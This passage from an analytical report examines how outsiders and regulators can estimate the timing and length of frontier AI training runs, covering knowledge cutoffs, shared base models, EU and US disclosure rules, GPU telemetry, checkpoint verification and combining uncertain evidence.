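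OpenAI seems to have done this with GPT-5.1, which it released in November 2025 with a stated cutoff of 30 September 2024. The model probably uses the same base as GPT-4o, which was released on 13 May 2024. If so, the original pretraining ended at least four and a half months before the cutoff. An analyst who treated the cutoff as the earliest possible end of pretraining would then have excluded the true date. The cutoff gives the earliest possible end only for the last stage that taught the model new facts.

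### Measuring a cutoff

A stated cutoff is a simplification, because training data seldom stops on a single day. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring an "effective cutoff", which can differ between sources of text. They collected monthly versions of the same Wikipedia articles and tested how well a language model predicted each one. If a model predicts the March 2022 versions best, its knowledge of Wikipedia probably dates from around then.

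Effective cutoffs were often far from the stated ones. One reason is that new collections of web pages still contain many old pages. Another is that deduplication software misses copies that differ slightly, so many copies of a text's older versions can stay in the data and outweigh the newest version.

This method needs the probability that the model gives to each token, which developers of closed models often withhold. Newer tests ask the model questions instead. For example, a tester can ask when various people died and plot the share of correct answers by month of death. For GPT-5.2, which has a stated cutoff of 31 August 2025, such a plot shows poor accuracy for deaths in most months between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The same test suggests that GPT-5.5's knowledge runs out around the end of 2024, about eleven months before its stated cutoff.

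OpenAI's stated dates may still be correct despite the difference. People keep writing about an event for years, so recent events have fewer mentions in the data, and the model learns them less well. Accuracy therefore tends to decline gradually instead of dropping on one date. A model may also fail to use what it has learned. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, has answered that the year cannot be 2026 and that any event in that year must be fictional. A model that treats mid-2024 as the present may similarly answer that someone who died in 2025 is still alive, even if it learned about the death in training.

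These problems make measured cutoffs too early. Such a cutoff is still a valid earliest date for the end of training, though a loose one. A cutoff that is too late is more harmful, because it could rule out the true date. Web search can cause this error by letting the model look up events it never learned about, so the tester has to switch it off. Lucky guesses can also cause it. Suppose a test has 40 questions about one month, and a model with no knowledge of that month has a 5% chance of guessing each answer correctly. The model will get at least one right 87% of the time, so a single correct answer is weak evidence that it knows about that month. It would get eight or more right by chance in fewer than one such test in a thousand.

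### Why a shared base matters

Most new releases come from chained runs that reuse an existing base. If two releases share a base, that base's pretraining must have ended before the earlier release. For a model released long after its base, the earlier release date puts a much tighter limit on when pretraining ended than the model's own release date does.

Developers occasionally disclose how their models are related. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. OpenAI has published less about how its models are related, but it has given outsiders one valuable clue, the pretraining loss of 13 models, which Cotra and Denain analysed. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later model o3 had roughly the same loss, although they scored 127 and 149 respectively on a combined measure of capability.

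This is what one would expect if OpenAI made o3 by applying much more reinforcement learning to GPT-4o's base, because that later stage, as Kaplan explains, does not affect pretraining loss. Two separate bases could also have the same loss, so the match is not proof. But if the two models do share a base, o3's pretraining had ended by May 2024, at least eleven months before Epoch AI's release date for o3, 16 April 2025. If GPT-5.1 also uses GPT-4o's base, its delay between the end of pretraining and release was at least 18 months. Both delays are much longer than any in the earlier table.

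### Prices, cutoffs and tokenizers

Where the loss is secret, outsiders can look for changes in a model's published details. These are the figures for five of OpenAI's models:

| Model | Release | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | $1.25 / $10 | 30 September 2024 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | 31 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | $1.75 / $14 | 31 August 2025 |
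| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | $2.50 / $15 | 31 August 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | $5 / $30 | 1 December 2025 |

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI used three base models, one for GPT-5.1, another for the next three models and a third for GPT-5.5. The price and the knowledge cutoff both change each time the base seems to change. The price also rose with GPT-5.4, which seems to have kept the same base, but that may be because GPT-5.4 can handle more than twice as much text at once as GPT-5.3-Codex.

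It is unclear whether GPT-5.2 has a new base model. Nesov thinks it has a new and somewhat larger one, while others believe OpenAI kept building on GPT-4o's base until GPT-5.5. Kan and colleagues call GPT-5.5 OpenAI's first new "scale up" of pretraining since GPT-4.5, but GPT-5.2 could still have a new base about the same size as GPT-4o's. A later knowledge cutoff doesn't settle the question, since OpenAI could have added the newer facts during mid-training.

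GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 show a similar dip in accuracy on the questions about deaths in late 2023. This would fit a common base whose training data thinned out towards the end of that year, with OpenAI later adding material from early 2024. GPT-5.2 has no such dip, which suggests a new base. But nobody appears to have measured how often unrelated models produce similar curves, so the error rate of this method is unknown.

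Prices are weaker evidence than they look, because a company can change them for reasons unrelated to the model's size, such as cheaper chips, a new competitor or a decision to accept a lower profit. Prices per token are also hard to compare if the company changes its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Claude Opus 4.7's new tokenizer can produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text, according to Kan and colleagues, so that text can cost up to 35% more at the same price per token.

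A new tokenizer is a sign of a new base, because a model learns during pretraining to work with a particular set of tokens. Customers can easily check for a new tokenizer by comparing how many tokens each model counts for the same text. But developers can also adapt an existing base to a new tokenizer with further training. Opus 4.7 cost the same per token as Opus 4.6, and Kan and colleagues found it only slightly better, which fits an updated base at least as well as a new one. An unchanged tokenizer is weak evidence that the base is the same, because developers often keep one tokenizer for several bases.

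A shared date is even weaker evidence that two models came from the same pretrained model. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two unnamed Anthropic models on a METR chart had the same dates as public models, and inferred that each pair came from one pretrained model. That is a reasonable guess, but a company can also finish or introduce two separately pretrained models on the same day.

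### Comparing weights and outputs

Much stronger tests exist for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Training begins from random weights, so two models that started separately have unrelated weights even if they learned from identical data. Post-training changes a base model's weights only modestly, so two models made from the same base remain recognisably alike.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for whether two models were trained separately. A network's internal units can change places without affecting its output, as long as their connections move with them. The test therefore measures how similar two models are with their units in the actual order, and again after random reshuffling. Separately trained models should be no more similar in the actual order than in a shuffled one. Across all 210 pairs of 21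 open models, the test correctly identified every pair with a common origin. A developer could hide a common origin by shuffling a model's units, so the paper also presents a version that matches units by their behaviour.

Outsiders can compare closed models only by their outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether two models are related. It gives both models the same prompts, counts how often they choose the same next token, and compares that rate with the rate for unrelated models. In tests on more than 600 models, 90–95% of the pairs the method flagged were related, and it found 80–90% of the related pairs. These models had at most 4 billion parameters, and most had undergone much lighter post-training than today's frontier models, so the error rates could well be higher for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

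Two models' outputs can also match because one model learned from the other. Kan and colleagues describe GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark as a smaller model that OpenAI distilled from GPT-5.3, meaning that OpenAI trained it to imitate the larger model. Distillation could make the two models give similar answers even though their weights differ. An analyst who took that similarity as a sign of a shared base model would attribute the smaller model to a pretraining run that didn't produce it.

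The later of two base models may have trained for longer than the time between them, because a company with several clusters can begin pretraining its next base before it has finished the current one. gw guesses that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, which is enough time for a run of three to four months. But gw also allows that OpenAI's runs may have overlapped, in which case Astra's could have been longer than the gap.

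## Reporting duties and measurements that need the developer's cooperation

A developer's logs contain nearly everything that outsiders try to infer about a run, including when each step ran and on which chips. Laws can require the developer to disclose some of this information, and inspectors with access to the chips can check it. EU law already requires developers to document how long training took, but they don't have to publish this.

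### When a run begins under EU rules

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP poses this risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

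In the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the "large pre-training run", the main run that builds its general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs before it don't count. For most models, the start of the large run is also the first step whose result carries over into the released model. OPT-175B is an exception, because Meta's abandoned run 11 was also a full-scale pretraining run, and the guidelines don't explain how to treat a false start of that size.

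Any later development of the model by the same provider belongs to the same lifecycle, even after the model is on sale. A series of training runs on one base model therefore counts as a single model, however long the pauses between runs, and the lifecycle has no end date that could serve as the end of training.

### Which training counts towards the total

As a general rule, providers should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, including pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of training data that is not public. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computing for all 100. If it builds a model from existing weights, it also has to count the computing behind those weights. Meituan would thus have to include the training of the half-sized model from which it built LongCat-Flash.

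Providers may leave out tests of the finished model, research whose only contribution was what people learned from it, and the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning. Run 11 would probably fall under the research exception. A provider that distils a small model from a large one may also leave out the large model's training.

These exceptions make it harder to compare a reported total with activity at a site. The excluded work can run on the same chips in the same months, so an accurate report can give a lower figure than an accurate estimate based on hardware and time. The guidelines don't mention steps that a developer discards after returning to an earlier checkpoint, so it's unclear whether they count.

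Providers may calculate total training compute from the model's size and data or from hardware, using the same formula as outside analysts, and have to aim for an error of no more than 30%. A reported 3e26 FLOP could therefore mean between 2.1e26 and 3.9e26. The top of that range is 1.9 times the bottom. An outsider who knew everything about a cluster except whether the run lasted 90 or 165 days would have about the same uncertainty. The guidelines don't require more accuracy than this, although a developer with good logs can do much better.

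### When notice is due

The current text of the Act, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once a model passes the threshold or the provider knows that it will. The guidelines say providers should estimate total training compute before the large run starts, because they have to plan the run and reserve chips in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), similarly proposed requiring notice when a developer commits the resources for pretraining.

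Early notice helps supervision but is poor evidence of when training started. A provider that finishes its plans in November may notify the Commission that month and begin training in January. The notice must give the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and the estimation method, but it doesn't have to give a start date. When the duty took effect on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected notices within two weeks for models that providers had trained, were training or planned to train, if they meant to release them after that date. A notice from those two weeks therefore doesn't show which stage a model had reached.

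The date on which a run actually passes the threshold would be much more informative, because a frontier model that starts from random weights passes it soon after training begins. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation reaches 1e25 FLOP in about three days, and one 14 times as large reaches it in about five hours.

Notices could also help with the dispute about Anthropic's postponed run. If Anthropic had estimated the compute of its next model by early November and intended to sell it in the EU, the guidelines would have required a notice before it announced the delay. Anthropic would then have described how far its plans had got before it had a delay to justify. But the notice would not prove that the company was ready to start in November.

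Models that a developer never intends to release may escape these duties. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, calls this a structural gap because a model can cause serious harm during internal testing. The guidelines narrow the gap by requiring notice before training is complete, but the duty still depends on a plan to sell the model. OpenAI would have to report a run like Arrakis if it meant to sell the resulting model, but might not have to if the run was only an experiment.

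### Who learns the training time

The duty to document training time is in the Act itself. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists "training time" beside computing resources and energy use among the details that providers have to record. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, includes a form that shows how exact the figures should be. The most exact ones are for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. National authorities get less detail:

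| Item | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days, to at least one significant figure | Under 1 month, 1–3 months, 3–6 months or over 6 months |
| Training compute | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Energy used for training | At least two significant figures | At least two significant figures |
| Release date | Exact | Exact |

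The ranges for national authorities are hardly better than what an outsider could guess from past runs. The energy figure may be more useful to the authorities, because one that knew the type of chip could convert energy into approximate chip-hours and use those to estimate compute more precisely than to an order of magnitude.

The AI Office can learn much more, although durations are reported to one significant figure, which makes some far more precise than others. "9 × 10¹ days" means between 85 and 95 days, while "1 × 10² days" means anything from 95 to almost 150. Dividing chip-days by days elapsed gives the average number of chips in use. The form's example lists 90 days, 400,000 A100-days and 200,000 H100-days, an average of about 6,700 chips.

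The AI Office can also check the entries against each other. Erben and colleagues propose that regulators compare the two ways of estimating compute. Suppose a provider reports 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.6e25 FLOP. If the provider also reports a million H100-days, the implied utilisation is 42% with 16-bit numbers, which is normal. Half a million H100-days would imply 84%, so the provider probably left part of the run out of the training time it reported.

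Providers also have to describe the period they measured, so the AI Office should be able to tell whether the figure covers pretraining alone or all of training. The form has no field for when training began or ended. The AI Office could still work out the latest possible start date from the release date and the length of training. If a model was released on 1 June after 90 days of training, its training must have started by 3 March.

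A provider must have this documentation when it puts the model on the market and keep it for ten years afterwards, but it hands it over only when the AI Office asks and gives a legal reason. The Office must keep the answers confidential. It gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received requests and that these concentrated on systemic risk, so they may not have covered training times. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers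 of general-purpose AI models*.

The public gets a summary of the content used for training, which at best narrows the possible dates of the run, as a knowledge cutoff does. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not their training dates.

### California and New York

American state laws reveal less about dates. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 1e26 operations, including the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The law applies to a developer training such a model even before the run is finished, but the developer doesn't have to announce that the run has begun. Huxiu notes that the main disclosure duties apply at deployment. The developer must then publish a report that includes the release date, but it doesn't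 have to say when training started or how long it took.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to California's law, including the 1e26 threshold.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
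| Threshold | 1e25 FLOP | 1e26 operations | 1e26 operations |
| Later training by the developer | Counts, with exceptions | Counts | Counts |
| Notice of a planned or current run | Within two weeks of knowing that it will pass the threshold | None | None |
| Record of training time | Required, for regulators on request | Not required | Not required |

A US executive order required developers to report training runs above 1e26 FLOP to the federal government from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). Only models larger than any known at the time would have passed that threshold.

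### Readings from the chips

All these laws rely on developers' own reports. An inspector could check a report against telemetry, the readings that chips take of their own activity. Rahman and Tajdari tested whether these readings show that a chip is training a model. Once a second, they recorded nine values that NVIDIA chips can provide without slowing down, including power, temperature, memory use and the flow of data in and out. Their 1,404 recordings, from nine types of chip, cover training, serving models and other work such as scientific computing and video rendering.

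The classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, calculates 166 statistics from each short window of readings and uses them to predict whether the chip was training. With 30-second windows, it separated training from the other two kinds of work with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of training windows and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training. On jobs that were not among its labelled examples, its accuracy averaged 97.6%, provided that nobody had tried to disguise the work.

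Accuracy was almost the same with shorter windows, and still 98.15% at five seconds, so in principle the classifier could place the start of a run to within a minute. The experiment did not test this, because each recording contained one job with one label. The recordings also lasted less than three minutes on average, whereas an inspector would mostly see the middle of jobs that run for weeks. Some of the statistics describe how memory fills in a job's first 30 seconds, which would not help an inspector who arrives later.

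False alarms would also be a problem. At the measured rate, a chip that never trained a model would be wrongly labeled as training about 88 times a day. Ignoring isolated labels, as with a facility's power meter, may not be enough, because some work resembles training for as long as it runs. Rahman and Tajdari found that 101 of 286 non-training setups had a ratio of arithmetic to data moved within the usual range for training. They therefore built the classifier to use patterns over time as well, but it might still mislabel some jobs for days, on every chip at once.

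An inspector could also add up the labels to estimate GPU-hours, which the compute formula needs, but would have to correct the total for false alarms. If 100,000 H100s spent 90 days on other work, a 3.06% error rate would produce 6.6 million GPU-hours of apparent training. At 40% utilisation, that is 9.4e24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, describes a verifier that uses only examples of training, taken from power readings on a single chip as it trained Llama models. The verifier measures how far a new recording is from those examples. Training runs of Qwen, another family of language models, were close, while serving models and training an image classifier were further away. BERT, an older kind of language model, was near the boundary. An inspector wouldn't need examples of every other kind of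 work, which is an advantage at a site where the work is unknown.

A series of such distances might show when training started or stopped, because the distance should fall when training starts and rise when it stops. But the study compared separate jobs and did not follow a chip from one job to the next. Someone would also have to choose the distance at which work stops counting as training, which is not an obvious choice, as BERT shows.

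Neither method identifies the model. Pretraining, fine-tuning and an unrelated run can all receive the same label, so the end of pretraining might not show if post-training followed on the same chips. Rahman and Tajdari did not record any reinforcement learning. They used at most eight chips in one machine, although they expect the heavy communication in larger runs to make training easier to recognise.

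### Probes on the power cable

Telemetry is only as trustworthy as the chip that reports it. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't alter the readings, which would require tamper-resistant hardware, signed data and protected monitoring software. A sensor on the chip's power cable would not depend on the chip's own reports. Rahman and Tajdari cite earlier research in which the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable revealed the structure of the neural network running on it.

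In their own experiments, they checked a chip's power readings from outside by plugging its desktop computer into a metered socket and comparing the two sets of readings during 49 jobs. In ordinary work, the power at the socket rose by 0.97 watts for every watt the chip reported, on top of a fixed 76 watts for the rest of the computer. The readings matched only loosely from second to second, with a typical error of 38 watts, but a chip that reported idling through a month of heavy work would be easy to catch.

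A cable probe could time a change in current far more precisely than dating a run requires. Only some chips would need probes, because the chips in a synchronised run start and stop together. But any new job can make the current jump, so a probe, like telemetry, has difficulty showing what the job was. A developer also has more reason to refuse a probe sensitive enough to reveal more about the model.

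### Training records as proof of dates

An inspector needs evidence from the model itself to show that two periods of activity belong to the same run. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme in which each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep records of every large run and would have to show which run produced any snapshot an inspector found. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile large numbers of chips outside the scheme.

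The records would include checkpoints, the training data in the order the model saw it, and the settings. Training is a repeatable calculation, so an inspector can load one checkpoint, repeat the recorded steps and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The inspector has to allow a small difference, because chips round numbers and may add them in different orders.

Repeating a whole run would take far too much compute, but repeating a sample is enough. If a developer has falsified a tenth of the segments between checkpoints, an inspector who repeats 29 segments chosen at random has a 95% chance of including at least one of the false ones. If each segment covers an hour of a 90-day run, this takes 1.3% of the run's compute, or 29 hours on a cluster of the same size. Shorter segments would reduce the compute needed, but the developer would have to store more checkpoints. Even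 daily checkpoints would fill about 6,000 terabytes over 90 days at 66 terabytes each, the upper limit for Llama 3.1 405B.

Checkpoints can link the parts of a training run before and after a pause, which power data cannot do. When a run pauses for a month and resumes at a site in another state, the first step at the new site starts from the last checkpoint at the old one, and an inspector can confirm this by repeating that step. The same test distinguishes a resumed run from a new one with the same cadence and power draw. It can also show that two released models share a base, and at which checkpoint they split.

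Checkpoints prove the order of events but not their dates, since a developer can write any date in a log. The developer can address this by giving the inspector a cryptographic hash of each checkpoint as training proceeds. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible. A hash received on 2 March proves that the checkpoint existed by then, and it doesn't reveal the weights.

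This gives only a latest date, because the developer could have produced the checkpoint months earlier. To set an earliest date, the inspector could issue an unpredictable number each day and require the developer to use it to shuffle the next day's training data. A checkpoint that depends on the number from 1 March cannot be older than 1 March. The inspector would also have to check that the run's first checkpoint was random or came from another verified run. Otherwise a developer could train in secret for two months and present the result as the start of a new run.

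Snapshots on the chips could also supply dates if the chips had clocks that the operator could not change. Suppose a chip at one site holds a snapshot from 10 March, a chip at another site holds one from 2 July, and both match checkpoints in the same chain. The run's calendar span was then at least 114 days. Public evidence seldom provides such a minimum.

### What the inspector has to trust

Records that a developer chooses to hand over can prove that a declared run took place, but not that the developer declared every run. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems. Shavit's snapshots address the second, because a snapshot that matches none of the records would expose an undeclared run. They work only if the chip's software is genuine, the list of chips is complete and inspectors can choose which chips to examine. Someone also has to provide computers that both sides trust for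 repeating training steps, because the inspector would handle the developer's weights and data on them.

Later plans try not to rely on any one of these. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. If the chips' own software is compromised, the attached devices or a member of staff might still reveal a false record. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it.

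The methods that depend on people need the least new technology. The AI Office already has a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report possible violations of the Act. An engineer who knew that a run had begun in March could use the channel to challenge a reported training time that implied a start in May, and the Office could then ask the developer for its logs.

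## Combining the signals into a range for run length

Most analysts have only a few dates, from sources of uneven quality, rather than a developer's logs or an engineer willing to talk. They want to combine these dates into a single range of run lengths, with some idea of which lengths are more likely.

### A procedure in four steps

1. Choose the model and the definition of run length that the estimate needs.
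2. Write down the earliest and latest possible dates for the start and the end, with the evidence for each.
3. Subtract likely pauses, if the estimate needs active training time.
4. Weight the lengths that remain by the prior and by how probable each signal would be at that length.

The definition comes first because a date that sets a firm limit under one definition can be irrelevant under another. The definition should also name a version of the model, because Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data centre team, has described the company's models as essentially in constant training, according to Muppidi, a reporter at The Information.

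If no evidence supports one of the four limits, the analyst should leave it blank. Filling in a typical value led Nesov to doubt that GPT-5.5 was Spud. Whether to count pauses depends on the estimate's purpose. A cost estimate should usually include them, because the company pays for its chips even while the chips are idle.

The weights come from a multiplication:

weight of a length = prior weight × P(signal 1 | length) × P(signal 2 | length) × …

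P(signal | length) is the probability of seeing the signal if the run had that length. A signal that is equally probable at every length doesn't change the estimate of run length, even if the signal looks striking.

For power meters, these probabilities come from simulations. The tracker by Kimpson and colleagues has a 96% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, so one positive window multiplies the odds of training by about 96, and one negative window divides them by about 25. The best disguise they found varies the amount of work in each training step and hides up to 73% of windows. At that rate, a negative window divides the odds by only 1.4. The day-long test catches at least 87% of disguised runs, so a whole day without a detection is stronger evidence and divides the odds by about eight.

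Disguise also makes the usual prior for run length too short. In small-scale tests, this disguise raised the compute needed for the same result by 93–267%. On the same chips, a run that would otherwise take 90 days would take between 174 and 330 days.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for leaks or company statements, so the analyst has to guess them. Writing the guesses down at least lets others adjust them and see how the range changes.

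### How repetition inflates the evidence

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each signal adds new information. Suppose a hypothetical run began on 1 March and lasted either 90 or 180 days, with both lengths initially equally likely. A newspaper then reports, citing one engineer, that training finished at the end of May. Such a report had a 60% chance of appearing if the run took 90 days and a 20% chance if it took 180, since the engineer might have mistaken a milestone for the end. The report is three times as probable if the run was short, so the chance of a short run rises from 50% to 75%.

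Two websites then repeat the story. An analyst who counts all three reports as independent evidence multiplies the odds by three for each one and gets 27 to 1, or 96%. But the websites would have repeated the story whether or not it was true, so the chance that it is true should stay at 75%. The mistake lowers the expected run length from 113 days to 93, and the chance of the longer run from one in four to one in 28.

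A second newspaper with its own source would deserve some weight, but less than another factor of three if that source might have heard the news from the same engineer.

### Epoch AI's evidence on GPT-4.5

To work out what OpenAI had spent on the GPT-4.5 training run, Epoch AI estimated that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and lasted 90 to 165 days. The ranges span the 10th to 90th percentiles, so for each one Epoch AI puts a 10% chance on the true value being lower and a 10% chance on it being higher.

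The estimate dates the run only in an unsourced remark that it "likely began in May, ended in September". Public reports fit both months. For the May start, OpenAI (2024) stated on 28 May that it had "recently begun" training a new model, and Seetharaman's account of Orion, later sold as GPT-4.5, agrees with this.

The September end rests on two pieces of reporting. OODA Loop (2024) relays a report in The Verge, based on one source, that OpenAI researchers held a happy hour in September to celebrate finishing the training. Tom's Hardware carried the same story, so the three articles count as one piece of evidence. The Verge also linked the timing to a post in which Altman looked forward to the "winter constellations", but that phrase hints at the name Orion, not at when training ended.

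The other report, a November 2024 Bloomberg article republished by TechCentral, said OpenAI had finished "an initial round of training in September" and had since put Orion through months of post-training. Bloomberg had its own sources, though one of them could be the person who spoke to The Verge. One of Bloomberg's sources correctly expected no release before early 2025, whereas The Verge had expected a launch by December.

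If the run started between 1 and 28 May and ended in September, it lasted between 96 and 152 days. Epoch AI's range is slightly wider at both ends, which is sensible because "recently" could mean April, and the run celebrated at a September party could have ended in late August.

The evidence on chips has weakened since Epoch AI made the estimate. Epoch AI cited a third-party estimate and Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, which it had analyzed using satellite images. But Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, updated in July 2026, gives the site only about 29,000 H100-equivalents until a second building opened around January 2025. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Applying the same factor to the chip count gives a range of 21,000 to 41,000, the top of which barely reaches the bottom of the earlier range.

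However, OpenAI trained the model at more than one site. *GPT 4.5*, a page of Lockwood's online notes, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, as saying that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster". The range of 40,000 to 100,000 may therefore be right for all the clusters together. If so, between 11,000 and 71,000 of the chips were at sites that Epoch AI's estimate does not name.

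### How much the length adds to the uncertainty

Multiplying the low chip count by the low run length gives 40,000 GPUs × 90 days × 24 hours ≈ 86 million GPU-hours. Multiplying the two high figures gives 396 million, 4.6 times as much. This range is too wide to be a 10th-to-90th percentile range, because the chip count and run length are unlikely to be both at their low extremes or both at their high extremes.

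A better method treats both as lognormal, which means that an estimate is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor. If they are also independent, their widths on a logarithmic scale combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

width = √[(ln(100,000 ÷ 40,000))² + (ln(165 ÷ 90))²] = √(0.916² + 0.606²) ≈ 1.10

The central estimate is 63,000 chips for 122 days, or 185 million GPU-hours, with a 10th to 90th percentile range of 107 million to 320 million. The 90th percentile is about three times the 10th, since e^1.10 is about 3.0.

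If OpenAI published the run's exact length, the uncertainty about the number of chips would remain, and the factor would fall only from 3.0 to 2.5. If it published the exact number of chips instead, the factor would fall to 1.8. Squaring the widths gives the larger uncertainty most of the weight, and the number of chips accounts for 70% of the sum of the squares.

The same method can estimate compute. If the run used 16-bit arithmetic and utilisation was 30–50% (also treated as a 10th-to-90th percentile range), the central estimate is about 2.6e26 FLOP and the range is 1.4e26 to 4.7e26, a factor of 3.4. Knowing the exact run length would reduce that factor to 2.9.

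### When the number of chips depends on the length

Run length and average chip count rise together if the developer adds chips during the run, because more of a longer run takes place after the cluster has grown. If GPT-4.5's training had continued into January 2025, for example, it could have used Goodyear's second building. The relationship reverses when a developer fixes the amount of training in advance, since a run on fewer chips then has to last longer.

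With *a* and *b* for the two widths, and ρ for the correlation between the logarithms of chips and length, the combined width is √(*a*² + *b*² + 2ρ*ab*). For GPT-4.5 this gives:

| Correlation | Factor when both are uncertain | Factor once the length is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| −0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Learning the run length helps most when longer runs tend to use more chips, because it then also narrows the range for the number of chips. It hardly helps when longer runs tend to use fewer chips, because the errors in length and chip count were already cancelling each other.

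As with Grok 3, a growing cluster also makes it wrong to multiply the final number of chips by the length.

Runs can also share errors. In their simulations of company spending, Denain and Wu drew one utilisation and one price in each repetition and applied them to every model, reasoning that these depend mostly on the market and the period. Similarly, two equal runs on the same cluster share any error in the estimated number of chips. If that number is uncertain by a factor of 2.5, so is the total for both runs. Drawing it separately for each run would let the errors partly cancel and give a misleading factor of 1.9.

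### A well-known cluster with a poorly known run

When outsiders know the site well, the length of the run becomes a larger source of uncertainty than the chips. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Epoch AI has six estimates of the power of each building, from 139 to 190 megawatts, a factor of 1.4. Suppose this spread describes the uncertainty about the chips, and the only evidence on length is the prior of two to six months. The combined uncertainty is then a factor of 3.1. Knowing the power exactly would reduce it only to 3.0, while knowing the length exactly would reduce it to 1.4. An analyst with a day to spare should therefore look for more evidence about dates here, rather than about chips as in GPT-4.5's case.

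Grok 4 comes close to this situation. xAI had published the size of its Colossus cluster, but little was known about the run itself. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours by scaling up the figure for Grok 3's training by an assumed amount, and it describes the company statements behind the estimate as "often vague". Any error in the Grok 3 figure would carry over to the Grok 4 estimate.

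Knowing a site well doesn't show how much of it a run used, and the site may be the wrong one, as Abilene probably was for the pretraining of GPT-5.5. A basic misunderstanding can also put the true value far outside an estimate's stated range. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site, and so calculated 1.5 gigawatts for one building, an unrealistic figure for its size.

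### Two rival accounts of GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's range assumes one run that ended in about September. In Seetharaman's account, OpenAI expected the run to last through November. A single run from May to November would fit that plan, but then the September reports must have described some milestone rather than the end of the run. Two chained runs would fit all of these dates if the first ended in September and the second started from its saved checkpoint after a gap and ended in November.

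The table applies the fourth step of the procedure to these accounts. The percentages are invented, except for the final weights, which are calculated from the others.

| Account | Starting weight | Chance of the September reports | Chance of the November plan | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run that ended in September | 60% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| One long run to the end of November | 20% | 10% | 60% | 7% |
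| Two chained runs with a gap | 20% | 60% | 50% | 33% |

The Verge's and Bloomberg's reports are in one column because they may share a source. Bloomberg's remark about post-training has no separate column because it comes from the same article as the September date.

The long-run account loses most of its weight, but how much it loses depends on how easily an insider could mistake a milestone for the end of the run. If the chance of the September reports under that account were 30% instead of 10%, its final weight would be 18%. The chained account gains the most weight because it fits both pieces of evidence. However, an analyst can explain almost any conflict between dates by adding another run and a gap, so the chained account should start with a low weight unless there is direct evidence of a second run.

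In February 2025, Fortune summarised Seetharaman's article as saying that OpenAI had conducted at least two large training runs for Orion, each lasting several months. In Seetharaman's article, one of the two large runs was probably Arrakis, a year earlier. Fortune's summary therefore repeats the article's signal but looks like evidence for a different account.

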